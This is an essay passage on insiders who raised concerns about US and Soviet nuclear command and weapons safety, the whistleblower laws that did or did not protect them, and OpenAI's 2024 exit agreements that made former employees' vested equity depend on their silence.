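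Blair's warnings probably had little to do with the change. When he raised the problem with his former superiors, they responded with indifference and sometimes hostility, according to The Simons Foundation's *Bruce G. Blair, PhD (1947-2020)*. The Air Force assured him and Brewer that it had taken "appropriate actions" because of their critique. But their article, published in September 1977, mentioned that work on a new enabling system was already under way, so the article cannot have been the cause. Blair's earlier letters might have helped, but the passage he quoted from the SAC history gives the sleeping crew member as the only reason for the change.

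The 2004 article therefore exposed a weakness that SAC had removed 27 years earlier. It could embarrass the Air Force, but it could neither help an enemy nor protect anyone. The 1977 article mattered for safety because it described the danger when the fix was at best incomplete. Congress demanded an explanation only after the zeros had become a popular story, 36 years after the repair.

The new lock also left gaps. Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008) reproduces a letter in which Blair pointed out that the military holds the codes that unlock the missiles and spreads them among several commanders so that an attack on the top command cannot prevent retaliation. A crew without the code can no longer start a war by itself, but a commander who has the code could send an order that looks lawful. Missile officer Harold Hering lost his career after asking how a crew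 could tell such an order from a lawful one. The code controller quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command lists the president among those who receive the codes, but Blair insisted that the president's codes can neither unlock a missile nor authorise the crews to fire it.

Blair also disliked the napping. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) explains that one crew can still launch a whole squadron after a wait of at least thirty minutes if the other crews are dead or fail to veto the command. In the 2008 letter, Blair described crew members who pulled the circuit breakers on their alarms to sleep better, and said it was not rare for the officer on watch to doze off too. A sleeping crew might miss its chance to veto.

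### The report its author could not read

After leaving the Air Force, Blair began a doctorate at Yale and interrupted it for five years to work at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. From 1982 to 1985 he led a secret study of nuclear command for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. In it, he examined whether a surprise Soviet strike could destroy the American leadership and its communications before anyone could order retaliation, an outcome planners called decapitation.

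When the draft went to the Pentagon for a security review, officials raised its classification so high that only the president and a few top defence officials could read it. Blair had a top secret clearance but was no longer allowed to read his own work, according to Time's *Dangerous Document*. The Pentagon sent someone to collect the copies and burn them in an incinerator at the offices of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One senior officer told the magazine that it was "the single most dangerous document I have ever seen." The congressional committees that had requested the study could not see it either.

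Parts of the argument were already public. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Panic at the Pentagon* objected that the Soviets already knew the conclusion, because Blair and others had published it in less detail. In his doctoral thesis, published as a book in 1985, Blair argued that the command system would not hold up in a nuclear war. *Bruce Blair* (von Hippel, 2023), a memorial lecture by a Princeton physicist who worked with Blair, compares the seizure's effect on the thesis to that of the label "Banned in Boston", which used to help sell films.

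This career let Blair speak with the authority of someone who had seen the secret evidence, while publishing only what he could support from other sources. Unlike readers of the Pentagon Papers, his readers had to trust him until someone else confirmed what he wrote, and a general eventually confirmed one important point. Blair said that SAC was ready to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. The public generally believed that the United States would absorb a Soviet attack before firing back. In an interview published in 1997, George Lee Butler, a former head of US Strategic Command, said that planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Butler later wrote to von Hippel that he had helped Blair as much as the bounds of secrecy allowed.

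Secrecy still prevented almost everyone from reading Blair's most detailed work, but he kept his access to people in power. He told Jacobson (2018), in *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, that he had briefed some 30 members of Congress on how a president orders a nuclear strike and how the procedure should change, though he did not expect them to change it.

### Valery Yarynich and the Dead Hand

Blair also studied how the Soviet Union had dealt with the danger of decapitation. One of his sources was Valery Yarynich, a former colonel and communications specialist in the Soviet rocket forces who had been on duty during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1984 Yarynich's superiors told him to perfect a troubled system called Perimeter, which would retaliate if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. It entered service in 1985, according to an obituary by the journalist David Hoffman in West Hawaii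 Today (2012). Yarynich cautiously described the system to Blair in the early 1990s.

Blair (1993) made the Soviet Perimeter system public in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, published in *The New York Times* on 8 October 1993. He attributed his account to unnamed Russians who had designed and operated the system and unnamed American officials who had confirmed key details. In a crisis, the general staff would switch Perimeter on by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker near Moscow. If instruments there then detected nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the general staff, the equipment would assemble a launch order and send it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the nuclear missiles would launch without their crews' help. The Soviets had rehearsed this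 in November 1984 with two missiles fired 40 minutes apart. American intelligence tracked both, but the launches looked like an ordinary test.

The Independent reported the next day that other specialists thought Blair's claim unlikely but by no means impossible. It is still unclear how automatic Perimeter was. Blair wrote that a small team in the bunker would carry out only mechanical steps. Hoffman, who had interviewed Yarynich, wrote that a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. If Hoffman is right, the system's nickname, "Dead Hand", is misleading, because living people would have made the final decision. Russian Defense Policy, a blog about the Russian military, notes that according to some sources the designers considered automatic sensors but never built them in. It also quotes the Russian general Viktor Yesin as saying that Perimeter still works and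 that Russia has improved it.

Blair wanted both countries to dismantle such arrangements, including American predelegation. Yarynich thought Perimeter could make war less likely, because a Soviet leader who was assured of retaliation did not have to fire at once on a doubtful warning for fear of losing the chance. Von Hippel also considers Perimeter less of a hair trigger than the American policy of launching on warning, because it requires nuclear explosions on Russian soil. But Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping the system secret was utter stupidity, since it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Thompson (2009) reported that he was still arguing that Russia should talk about it openly.

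Yarynich published a fuller account under his own name in 2003, in a book on nuclear command. Blair's Center for Defense Information published it in the United States, and it did not appear in Moscow. Hoffman wrote that Yarynich had taken personal risks, because Russians remained guarded about the subject even after the Soviet Union fell, but did not say that anyone had punished him. An extract on History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* describes Yarynich in a Washington restaurant in March 2009, aged 72, still looking over his shoulder and whispering when he talked about Perimeter.

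Few people had paid attention since Blair described the system in one of the world's best-known newspapers. When Thompson's article about it appeared in *Wired* that September, 16 years after Blair's, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) called it "a public unveiling". Yarynich spent his last years trying to persuade the American and Russian governments to take their missiles off high alert and share the secrets of how they controlled them. He believed they could then deter each other with far fewer warheads. Neither government was interested, and he died in Moscow in December 2012.

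## How were nuclear insiders who spoke up at the time treated?

Ellsberg held back most of his nuclear material for decades, and Blair complained only after leaving the Air Force. Major Harold Hering was still serving when he raised his concern in a classroom at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in 1973.

Hering had flown rescue helicopters under enemy fire in the Vietnam War. The Air Force was moving pilots of his age to desk jobs, so he retrained as a missile launch officer to stay near the front line. In an interview for Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), he recalled being satisfied with the checks on launch crews, which included giving both officers pistols in case one of them went rogue. Then a class touched on pre-emptive strikes, in which the United States would fire first, and he realized that nobody had told the trainees about any check on the president. He asked the instructor about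 it after class, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be trusting one man's judgment without knowing of any safeguard. The Air Force removed him from training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he did not need to know the answer. He replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being", according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

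A military judge offered to tear up the letter and forget the matter, but Hering still wanted an answer and wrote to members of Congress and the president. Eventually he asked for a different assignment. The Air Force instead withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, stopped him from flying, permanently disqualified him from nuclear duty and revoked his top secret clearance. After two years of appeals, it ordered him to retire, and he became a long-distance truck driver.

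General Russell Dougherty, who commanded SAC, gave the Air Force's version of the case. He wrote that Hering had repeatedly promised to turn his key but then attached conditions, such as whether he thought the order was legal or the launch was a moral necessity. Hering told Radiolab that this was false and that he had never used those words. His letter supports him on the main point, since he promised in it to obey. But a commander could fairly wonder how an officer who was open about his troubled conscience would behave when the order came.

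Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, gave the programme the usual reason for such strictness, that nuclear weapons deter an enemy only if the enemy believes crews will fire. That is a good argument against letting crews decide for themselves whether a war is justified, but a weaker one against telling them what checks exist higher up, which is all Hering said he wanted. The shortage of time doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies only when enemy missiles are already on their way. Hering had been troubled by the case of a president planning a first strike, who has no such deadline.

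Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly had a similar worry. As Nixon's presidency was collapsing, he was said to have sent word that anyone who received unusual orders from the president should check with him first. This safeguard was improvised, and his authority to impose it was doubtful. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, concluded that the defense secretary is not in the nuclear chain of command. He relied on Air Force doctrine from 2015, in which the order passes from the president to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and on William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, who said the same.

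Members of Congress discussed Hering's case in the 1976 hearings on the first use of nuclear weapons, which Wellerstein calls the only serious hearings Congress had held on the subject. Four decades later, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president could launch a nuclear first strike. Congress has not passed such a law, and Hering's question remains unsettled after more than fifty years.

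Hering later worked as a counsellor for the Salvation Army and volunteered on a suicide hotline. He told Slate that he had thought he acted properly but had felt ashamed, and that for years he avoided military facilities open to him as a retired officer. He also said he would ask the question again.

### Advice that stayed in the White House

In the autumn of 1979, William Odom, an Army officer on President Carter's national security staff, argued in a secret memo that the government should cancel launch under attack, an option that had just been added to the war plan. It was a version of the launch on warning that Blair criticised.

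The National Security Archive (2019) published the memo with other records of the debate. Odom wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that US missiles were under attack. He also thought planners had chosen the targets badly, since many American warheads would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions and radiation from the first wave could destroy many of the warheads in the second.

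Odom wanted Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to ask Defense Secretary Harold Brown to withdraw the option. The memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. The option stayed in the plan, and during the 1980s planners extended it from Minuteman missiles to bombers and submarines.

On 9 November 1979, a few weeks after Odom wrote, the North American air defence command received a false warning of a Soviet attack. This bore out his fear that warnings could be wrong, though satellites and other sensors helped to reveal the error. Officials had known about the problem since at least Nixon's first year in office, when a White House paper reported that half of the initial alerts from one type of radar were mistaken. A 1978 Pentagon study said that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but should not have to. Brown still supported the option as an interim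 measure, because uncertainty about whether the United States would launch might discourage the Soviets from attacking.

Odom lost an argument with people who already understood the risk, but his career did not suffer. He became a lieutenant general and ran the National Security Agency from 1985 to 1988. Advising Brzezinski was his job, and he had questioned a war plan without raising any doubt about whether he would obey orders. But almost nobody outside the government could know he had objected until the memo became public, about forty years after he wrote it and eleven years after his death.

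Later presidents shared some of his doubts. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental launch. Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither president removed the option.

### Sixteen years of briefings

Bob Peurifoy got much more of what he wanted. He was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the arming and firing parts of US nuclear weapons. He became its director of weapon development in September 1973 and read through the known accident reports, which frightened him.

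He worried that a crash or fire could damage a weapon's wiring in unpredictable ways. Sandia's tests showed that heat could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor, and that melted solder could reconnect a broken circuit. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, a single switch prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding at full force. Blair cited a document, in his review of a history of nuclear accidents, listing at least 1,200 US weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. Secrecy often kept such information from the engineers responsible for safety.

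Sandia had worked out a remedy by 1972. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) explains how it works. Designers put the critical firing parts in a protected region with two "strong links", switches that must both close before the weapon can arm. One closes only when it receives a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other only when it senses the motion of the weapon's intended flight. The region also contains a "weak link", which breaks if a fire overheats the weapon, preventing it from arming. The government had required since 1968 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident be no more than one in a million, but it had not refitted the older bombs to meet that standard.

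In early 1974 Peurifoy and Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, asked the laboratory's managers to support refitting or retiring these weapons. Some objected that this would imply Sandia had made mistakes. Peurifoy and Fowler then briefed Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of building nuclear weapons, without result. Fowler followed up with a formal letter to Graves, whose heading survives in Sandia Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*. The letter angered officials because they could no longer say that nobody had told them. They responded mainly by ordering more studies.

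From 1975, Peurifoy's colleagues showed burnt circuit boards to anyone who would listen. *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US* puts the number of people briefed by 1990 at more than 5,000, though most of them probably worked at Sandia. The armed services controlled the weapons after delivery and preferred to spend money on new ones. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to refit some old bombs as long as this did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work on the Mark 28, a widely used bomb, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

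Peurifoy had more power over new designs, because they needed his approval to enter the stockpile. He refused to approve any that lacked the new safety devices, and the first bombs with these devices entered service in 1976. By the late 1980s, safer models had replaced most of the types listed in Fowler's letter. Those still in use included the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert. In September 1980, a bomber loaded with these missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told senators in a closed hearing that the result could otherwise have been worse than Chernobyl.

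In 1988 a government panel under Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, warned that the risk of an accident was still unacceptable. Moe briefed military and civilian officials, again with little effect. The following year Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, where Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour. Glenn raised the matter with Energy Secretary James Watkins, who had not heard about it. Watkins told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and made sure President Bush heard too.

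Press reports and Congress then added pressure. In May 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told a Senate hearing that the bombers should stop carrying the SRAM-A on alert. Their testimony appeared to surprise both departments, according to a Washington Post report in the Roanoke Times (1990). An Air Force spokesman replied that the missile was safe. Cheney took it off alert temporarily the next month and permanently in December. In a tribute to Peurifoy, Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) says the whole effort took twelve years, but sixteen had passed since Fowler's letter.

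The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine weapons safety. Their December 1990 report largely vindicated Peurifoy. The physicists were troubled that "serious issues that had been known for at least a decade remained unattended", and recommended the new electrical safety system for every weapon in the stockpile.

Drell's panel also explained why safety concerns had so often led to no action. The armed service that used a weapon chaired the committees that reviewed its safety, and most members reported to that service, so their careers gave them a conflict of interest. The panel proposed independent "red teams" that would look for dangers and could take unresolved disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted to require the people in charge of a weapon to prove it was safe, so that engineers like Peurifoy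 would no longer have to prove it was dangerous.

Kidder was less worried, and in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the nuclear safety record perfect. No US weapon had ever exploded with a nuclear yield by accident, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If 32 serious accidents produce no nuclear explosion, the true risk could still be as high as about 9% per accident, at 95% confidence. Even 1,200 incidents without an explosion would only rule out a risk above roughly one in 400, assuming all of them were equally dangerous. Both limits are far above the one in a million that the government required.

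The end of the Cold War also helped Peurifoy, because the military needed fewer weapons and could retire the old ones instead of paying to refit them. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* attributes much of the improvement in the early 1990s to these retirements. But the Navy kept a Trident missile warhead whose explosive was easier to set off by accident than the alternative, although the panel had singled it out for review.

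Peurifoy received a poor performance rating in 1989 but kept his job until he retired in 1991. He obeyed the secrecy rules throughout. Moe thought, probably correctly, that resigning to campaign in public would have meant losing his clearances and his influence over new designs. But Bill Stevens, who had headed Sandia's nuclear safety department, credited a press leak with helping to get the SRAM-A off alert. Peurifoy later said he regretted not being braver.

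### The technician who went to a newspaper

Mordechai Vanunu suffered far more than any of these Americans. He worked from the 1970s as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, part of the time in an underground plant that extracted plutonium for weapons. Israel neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, and Vanunu believed that its citizens had a right to know. Before he lost his job in 1985, he secretly took about 60 photographs inside the centre.

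In September 1986 Mordechai Vanunu gave his photographs and a detailed description of Israel's Dimona nuclear plant to *The Sunday Times* in London, which had nuclear scientists check his account. While the paper was still preparing its story, an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist persuaded him to fly with her to Rome. Israeli agents drugged him there and took him to Israel by sea. The paper published the story on 5 October, and its experts estimated that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought.

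An Israeli court tried Vanunu in secret, convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served the full term, more than eleven years of it in solitary confinement. After his release in April 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission, and jailed him again for breaking these rules.

Vanunu's photographs let outside experts test his claims, which Ellsberg's notes might not have done. The public learned about the plant within weeks of his going to the newspaper. But forty years later, Israel still has not given up its weapons, opened Dimona to international inspectors or officially admitted that the arsenal exists. Vanunu had also disclosed technical details of weapons production, which gave the government a stronger case against him than if he had revealed only that the weapons existed.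 That does not justify kidnapping him or holding him in solitary confinement for eleven years.

### Why good intentions are no defence

An American who did what Vanunu did would face prosecution under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant deliberately gave national defence information to someone who had no right to it. If the defendant didn't pass it on in a document or similar object, they must also show that he had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Courts have generally required proof that the government was keeping the information secret and that its release could do damage. The jury does not have to consider whether the public benefited.

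A defendant charged with leaking secrets cannot win by arguing that the disclosure was in the public interest. When Ellsberg's lawyer asked him at his trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge did not let him answer. An appeals court took a similar approach in 1988 to Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst who had sent satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a British military magazine. Morison said he wanted the public to understand the Soviet naval threat. The court held that he had acted wilfully if he knew that the law forbade what he was doing, whatever his reasons. Motive can still affect the sentence after a defendant is convicted.

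The government argues that without this rule, each of the thousands of people who hold secrets could decide which ones the public needs to know. A trial about the benefits of a leak might also force prosecutors to reveal more secrets to prove the harm. These are serious problems, but a legislature can write a narrower defence. Canada's secrecy law lets some intelligence staff argue that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the harm, usually only if they had first tried official channels.

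Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or the production of their fuel, is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists unless the government has released it. Most other secrets become classified only when an official decides that their release would cause damage. The Act's rule can apply to people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

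A person who discloses born-secret data can face up to ten years in prison if they have reason to believe it will harm the United States or help another country, and up to life if they intend it to. Peurifoy could brief thousands of colleagues and officials with the right clearance, but he would have risked prosecution for explaining a warhead's faults to a reporter. War plans and launch procedures mostly fall under the ordinary classification system, so an officer who leaked them would mainly risk prosecution under the Espionage Act.

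### Official channels that came later

Hering had almost no legal protection when he asked his question. Service members could write to Congress, but Congress did not fully ban reprisals until it passed the Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988. The act protected reports to members of Congress and to inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government departments. Later amendments added reports to a service member's own chain of command. A report can qualify if it concerns a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law.

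This might have protected Hering's later letters to Congress, but the Air Force removed him from training before he wrote them. It is less clear whether a question to an instructor would count as a report of danger. Commanders could also have argued that they were judging his reliability and would have removed any officer who gave such answers.

Losing a security clearance was a particular problem, since nobody can do secret work without one. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. A supervisor could therefore punish someone by targeting their clearance and avoid a hearing on whether the decision was fair.

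Intelligence staff had to wait even longer for protection from retaliation. A 1998 law let them take an "urgent concern" involving classified information to the intelligence committees in Congress, normally through an inspector general, but it did not ban retaliation. President Obama issued a directive in 2012 that banned it, including the revoking of security clearances, and Congress put much of the directive into law in 2014. Employees can ask inspectors general to review their treatment, but they generally cannot sue.

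The 1998 law also excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters" from urgent concerns. That exclusion would probably cover a memo like Odom's even if its author worked for an intelligence agency. Odom thought the government had knowingly chosen a dangerous policy. He was not reporting a crime or a hidden fault, and these channels were not designed for complaints like his.

### Why power workers got more protection

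Workers in civilian nuclear power have had stronger rights since 1978, when Congress added a whistleblower section, now Section 211, to the Energy Reorganization Act. That 1974 law created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants. Section 211 bars employers from firing or otherwise punishing a worker for reporting a suspected breach of the nuclear safety laws, refusing to take part in one, or testifying about one to Congress or in an official proceeding.

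Some employers argued that the law did not protect workers who complained only to their managers, and one appeals court agreed with them in 1984. Other courts disagreed, and Congress settled the matter in 1992 by explicitly protecting internal reports. It also extended the deadline for filing a complaint with the Department of Labor from 30 days to 180.

To win, a worker has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer can still escape liability if it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This division of the burden matters because employers nearly always have another explanation, such as poor performance, and hold most of the evidence about it. Workers who deliberately cause a safety violation lose the protection unless the employer told them to do it.

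The Department of Labor can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages, compensation and legal costs. Since 2005, workers have been able to go to federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within a year. The regulator may not delay action on a serious safety hazard while the employment dispute continues. Members of Congress have since based AI bills on similar protections.

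Power workers probably gained these rights because their reports were useful to the government. An inspector can't watch every weld in a reactor, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission depends on people inside the plant to report bad work. The commission can then order repairs or shut the plant down. Most of what workers report isn't classified, and a court can compare it with written safety rules. The employer is usually a company, so protecting its workers doesn't require the president or the armed forces to give up control.

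Some nuclear workers who spoke up became well known. Karen Silkwood, a technician who had complained about safety at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, died in a car crash in 1974 on her way to meet a reporter. In 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and told Congress that the company's reactors were unsafe. Congress passed protections for nuclear whistleblowers in 1978, a few months before the Three Mile Island accident.

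A war planner had no comparable regulator to report to. The plan that alarmed Ellsberg would have killed hundreds of millions of people even if the military carried out its orders properly, and no nuclear safety rule forbade it. A court asked to protect him would have had to judge national strategy, which American judges usually leave to the president and Congress.

Weapons engineers were in an intermediate position, since a bomb that might explode in a fire has a safety fault, much as a reactor can. In 1992, the year after Peurifoy retired, Congress extended section 211 to most of the Energy Department's contractors, including companies that run weapons laboratories. The change protected the jobs of contractors' employees who reported a hazard through lawful channels, but gave them no right to disclose classified information to the public.

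## How did OpenAI's exit agreements keep former employees quiet?

OpenAI threatened to take back former employees' vested equity, since it could not threaten them with prison. Vox, which published the leaked paperwork in May 2024, reported that OpenAI staff often got most of their expected pay as equity. They assumed nobody could take back vested equity, any more than last year's salary.

### What a departing employee signed

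When an employee resigned in early 2024, OpenAI (2024) sent them a letter and a contract headed "General Release". According to the letter, departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested equity, but the contract lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven days.

The contract began as a release of claims, which is usually a promise not to sue. The employee gave up every claim against OpenAI that the law allows, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. Employers normally pay for such a promise, for instance with a few months' salary, but OpenAI offered only the equity that the employee had already earned.

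Beyond its terms on lawsuits, the contract required the employee not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also covered statements about the company's officers, directors and investors. It had no end date and no exception for statements that were true or already public. When OpenAI's board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. A former employee who had signed the release and then publicly agreed with the board, quoting only its announcement, would have risked their equity.

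A separate clause barred employees from disclosing confidential information without written consent from the chief operating officer, and defined that information broadly enough to include staffing, policies, practices and even "philosophies". Together, the two clauses covered criticism based on either inside knowledge or newspaper reports.

The employee also had to keep the terms of the contract secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of these people told anyone else. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. The leaked text mentions only the terms and the sum of money, but a former employee could hardly have explained their silence without revealing a term.

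This clause probably did as much as the ban on criticism to keep former employees quiet. Outsiders could not tell whether former staff were quiet because they were content or because they had signed an agreement. People considering a job at OpenAI could not learn from former employees what terms they would face when they left.

If a former employee broke any of these promises, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. An employee who signed could therefore still lose the equity years later over a critical remark. Most disputes would have gone to private arbitration in San Francisco, so the public might never have heard of them.

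### Why the equity was so easy to threaten

OpenAI's employees held units, which entitled them to a share of future profits, through a holding company called Aestas, LLC. Because OpenAI was private, they could not sell these units on the stock market, as employees of a public company such as Google can sell their shares. Under the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a quarter of an employee's units normally vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three.

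Vested units were still hard to turn into money. Holders could not sell them without the company's consent, and those who left had no right to make the company buy them back. The front page of the agreement warned that the company might never make a profit and was free to reinvest all its cash. In practice, staff sold their units through tender offers, which were occasional sales to buyers the company had approved. The holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity with Altman as chief executive, decided the timing and price of each sale and who could take part.

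A person excluded from these sales would still own the units. They might get some money if OpenAI one day distributed profits, and the company could choose to buy them out at fair market value. But they could not force either, so equity worth millions might have earned them no money for decades.

The agreement also let the company cancel units outright. If a departing employee did not sign a release within 60 days, their units fell to zero. The company could also reduce a person's units to zero if it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox described this second power as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed. The Aestas agreement's wording is narrower, but it could easily have covered a prominent critic.

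New employees could not have predicted the ban on criticism from these clauses. The agreement required a general release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", but that requirement did not mention criticism. OpenAI could add further promises to the release and present them when the employee was leaving and had the most to lose.

OpenAI pressed departing employees hard to sign. When one asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. OpenAI warned another employee, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity", and said it was doing things by the book. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Yet the contract required employees to confirm that they were signing voluntarily and without duress.

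Most former employees gave in and signed. One man refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that no longer mentioned cancelling his units, but it warned that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI could have carried out that threat and still said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

### Kokotajlo's choice

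Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after two years and did not sign the exit agreement. AIWI cites press estimates that his equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million, and he said it made up 85% of his family's wealth. If those figures are about right, refusing would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. He admitted that he did not really know how to value the equity, which is understandable because he could sell it only when OpenAI allowed it.

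He had no particular disclosure in mind. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, that he was not sure yet what he would want to say, and that he was "a bit scared of media attention". Refusing to sign the release preserved his right to give an opinion, but he still could not reveal what he knew because of the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. When he posted in June 2024 that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, he revealed no secret, but he could have lost the equity for that post if he had signed the release.

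*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote to track who was under the agreements, names several former employees who said they had not signed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, was therefore not quite right that everyone had signed before Kokotajlo. At least one person who responded to the post had left before any equity vested and so had nothing to lose. But the post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Kokotajlo was unusual mainly because he told the public what he was giving up.

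### How the terms came undone

Kokotajlo's first posts about leaving, in April, did not mention the agreement. He confirmed on 11 May that he had refused to sign it, in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, and the 85% figure spread quickly on social media. Piper's first article appeared in Vox on 17 May. She later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of its publication.

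A spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the documents should never have contained a provision about cancelling equity, that the company had never used it, and that he had not known about it. At first he only promised to leave people's equity alone and fix the paperwork. After Vox published the documents on 22 May, OpenAI said it would also remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them.

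The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released a majority of past employees from the clauses. The company was vaguer about tender offers, telling Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change.

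Within two weeks of Kokotajlo's comment, OpenAI dropped terms that dated from 2019. Publicity was enough to end them because OpenAI had little to gain by defending them. It needed to keep recruiting researchers, who now knew that the company might use their pay as leverage when they left, and suing a former employee for criticising it would have confirmed the story. It remains unknown whether an arbitrator would have enforced the agreements.

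### Who knew

In his apology, Altman wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

The documents make both accounts harder to believe. Altman's name is on the signature page of the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023, which contains the rule that units fall to zero without a release. Kwon signed the exit letter, which plainly told employees that they had to sign to keep their equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release for the company.

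Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the papers suggested that Altman did know. His signature does not prove this, because the rule is on about the fiftieth page of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. The clause mentions a release of claims but not the ban on criticism, so Altman could have read it without learning of the ban. But he denied knowing about the threat to equity, which the clause states explicitly.

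Kwon's position is weaker because he signed the exit letter as general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, and the sentence about equity is hard to miss. Staff may have routinely added his signature to each letter, but even then he was responsible for the wording. Some employees plainly knew about the threat, because they were using it in emails that same spring.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how far he was involved in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov was working for a competitor by then, but he also said that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won, which gave him a financial reason to stay quiet. His declaration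 is one man's testimony, and Goldman cites no document that would confirm or refute it.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

Even after OpenAI's retreat, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about the agreements in June 2024 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Their lawyers sent a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the letter public that month, after the newspaper obtained a copy from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley.

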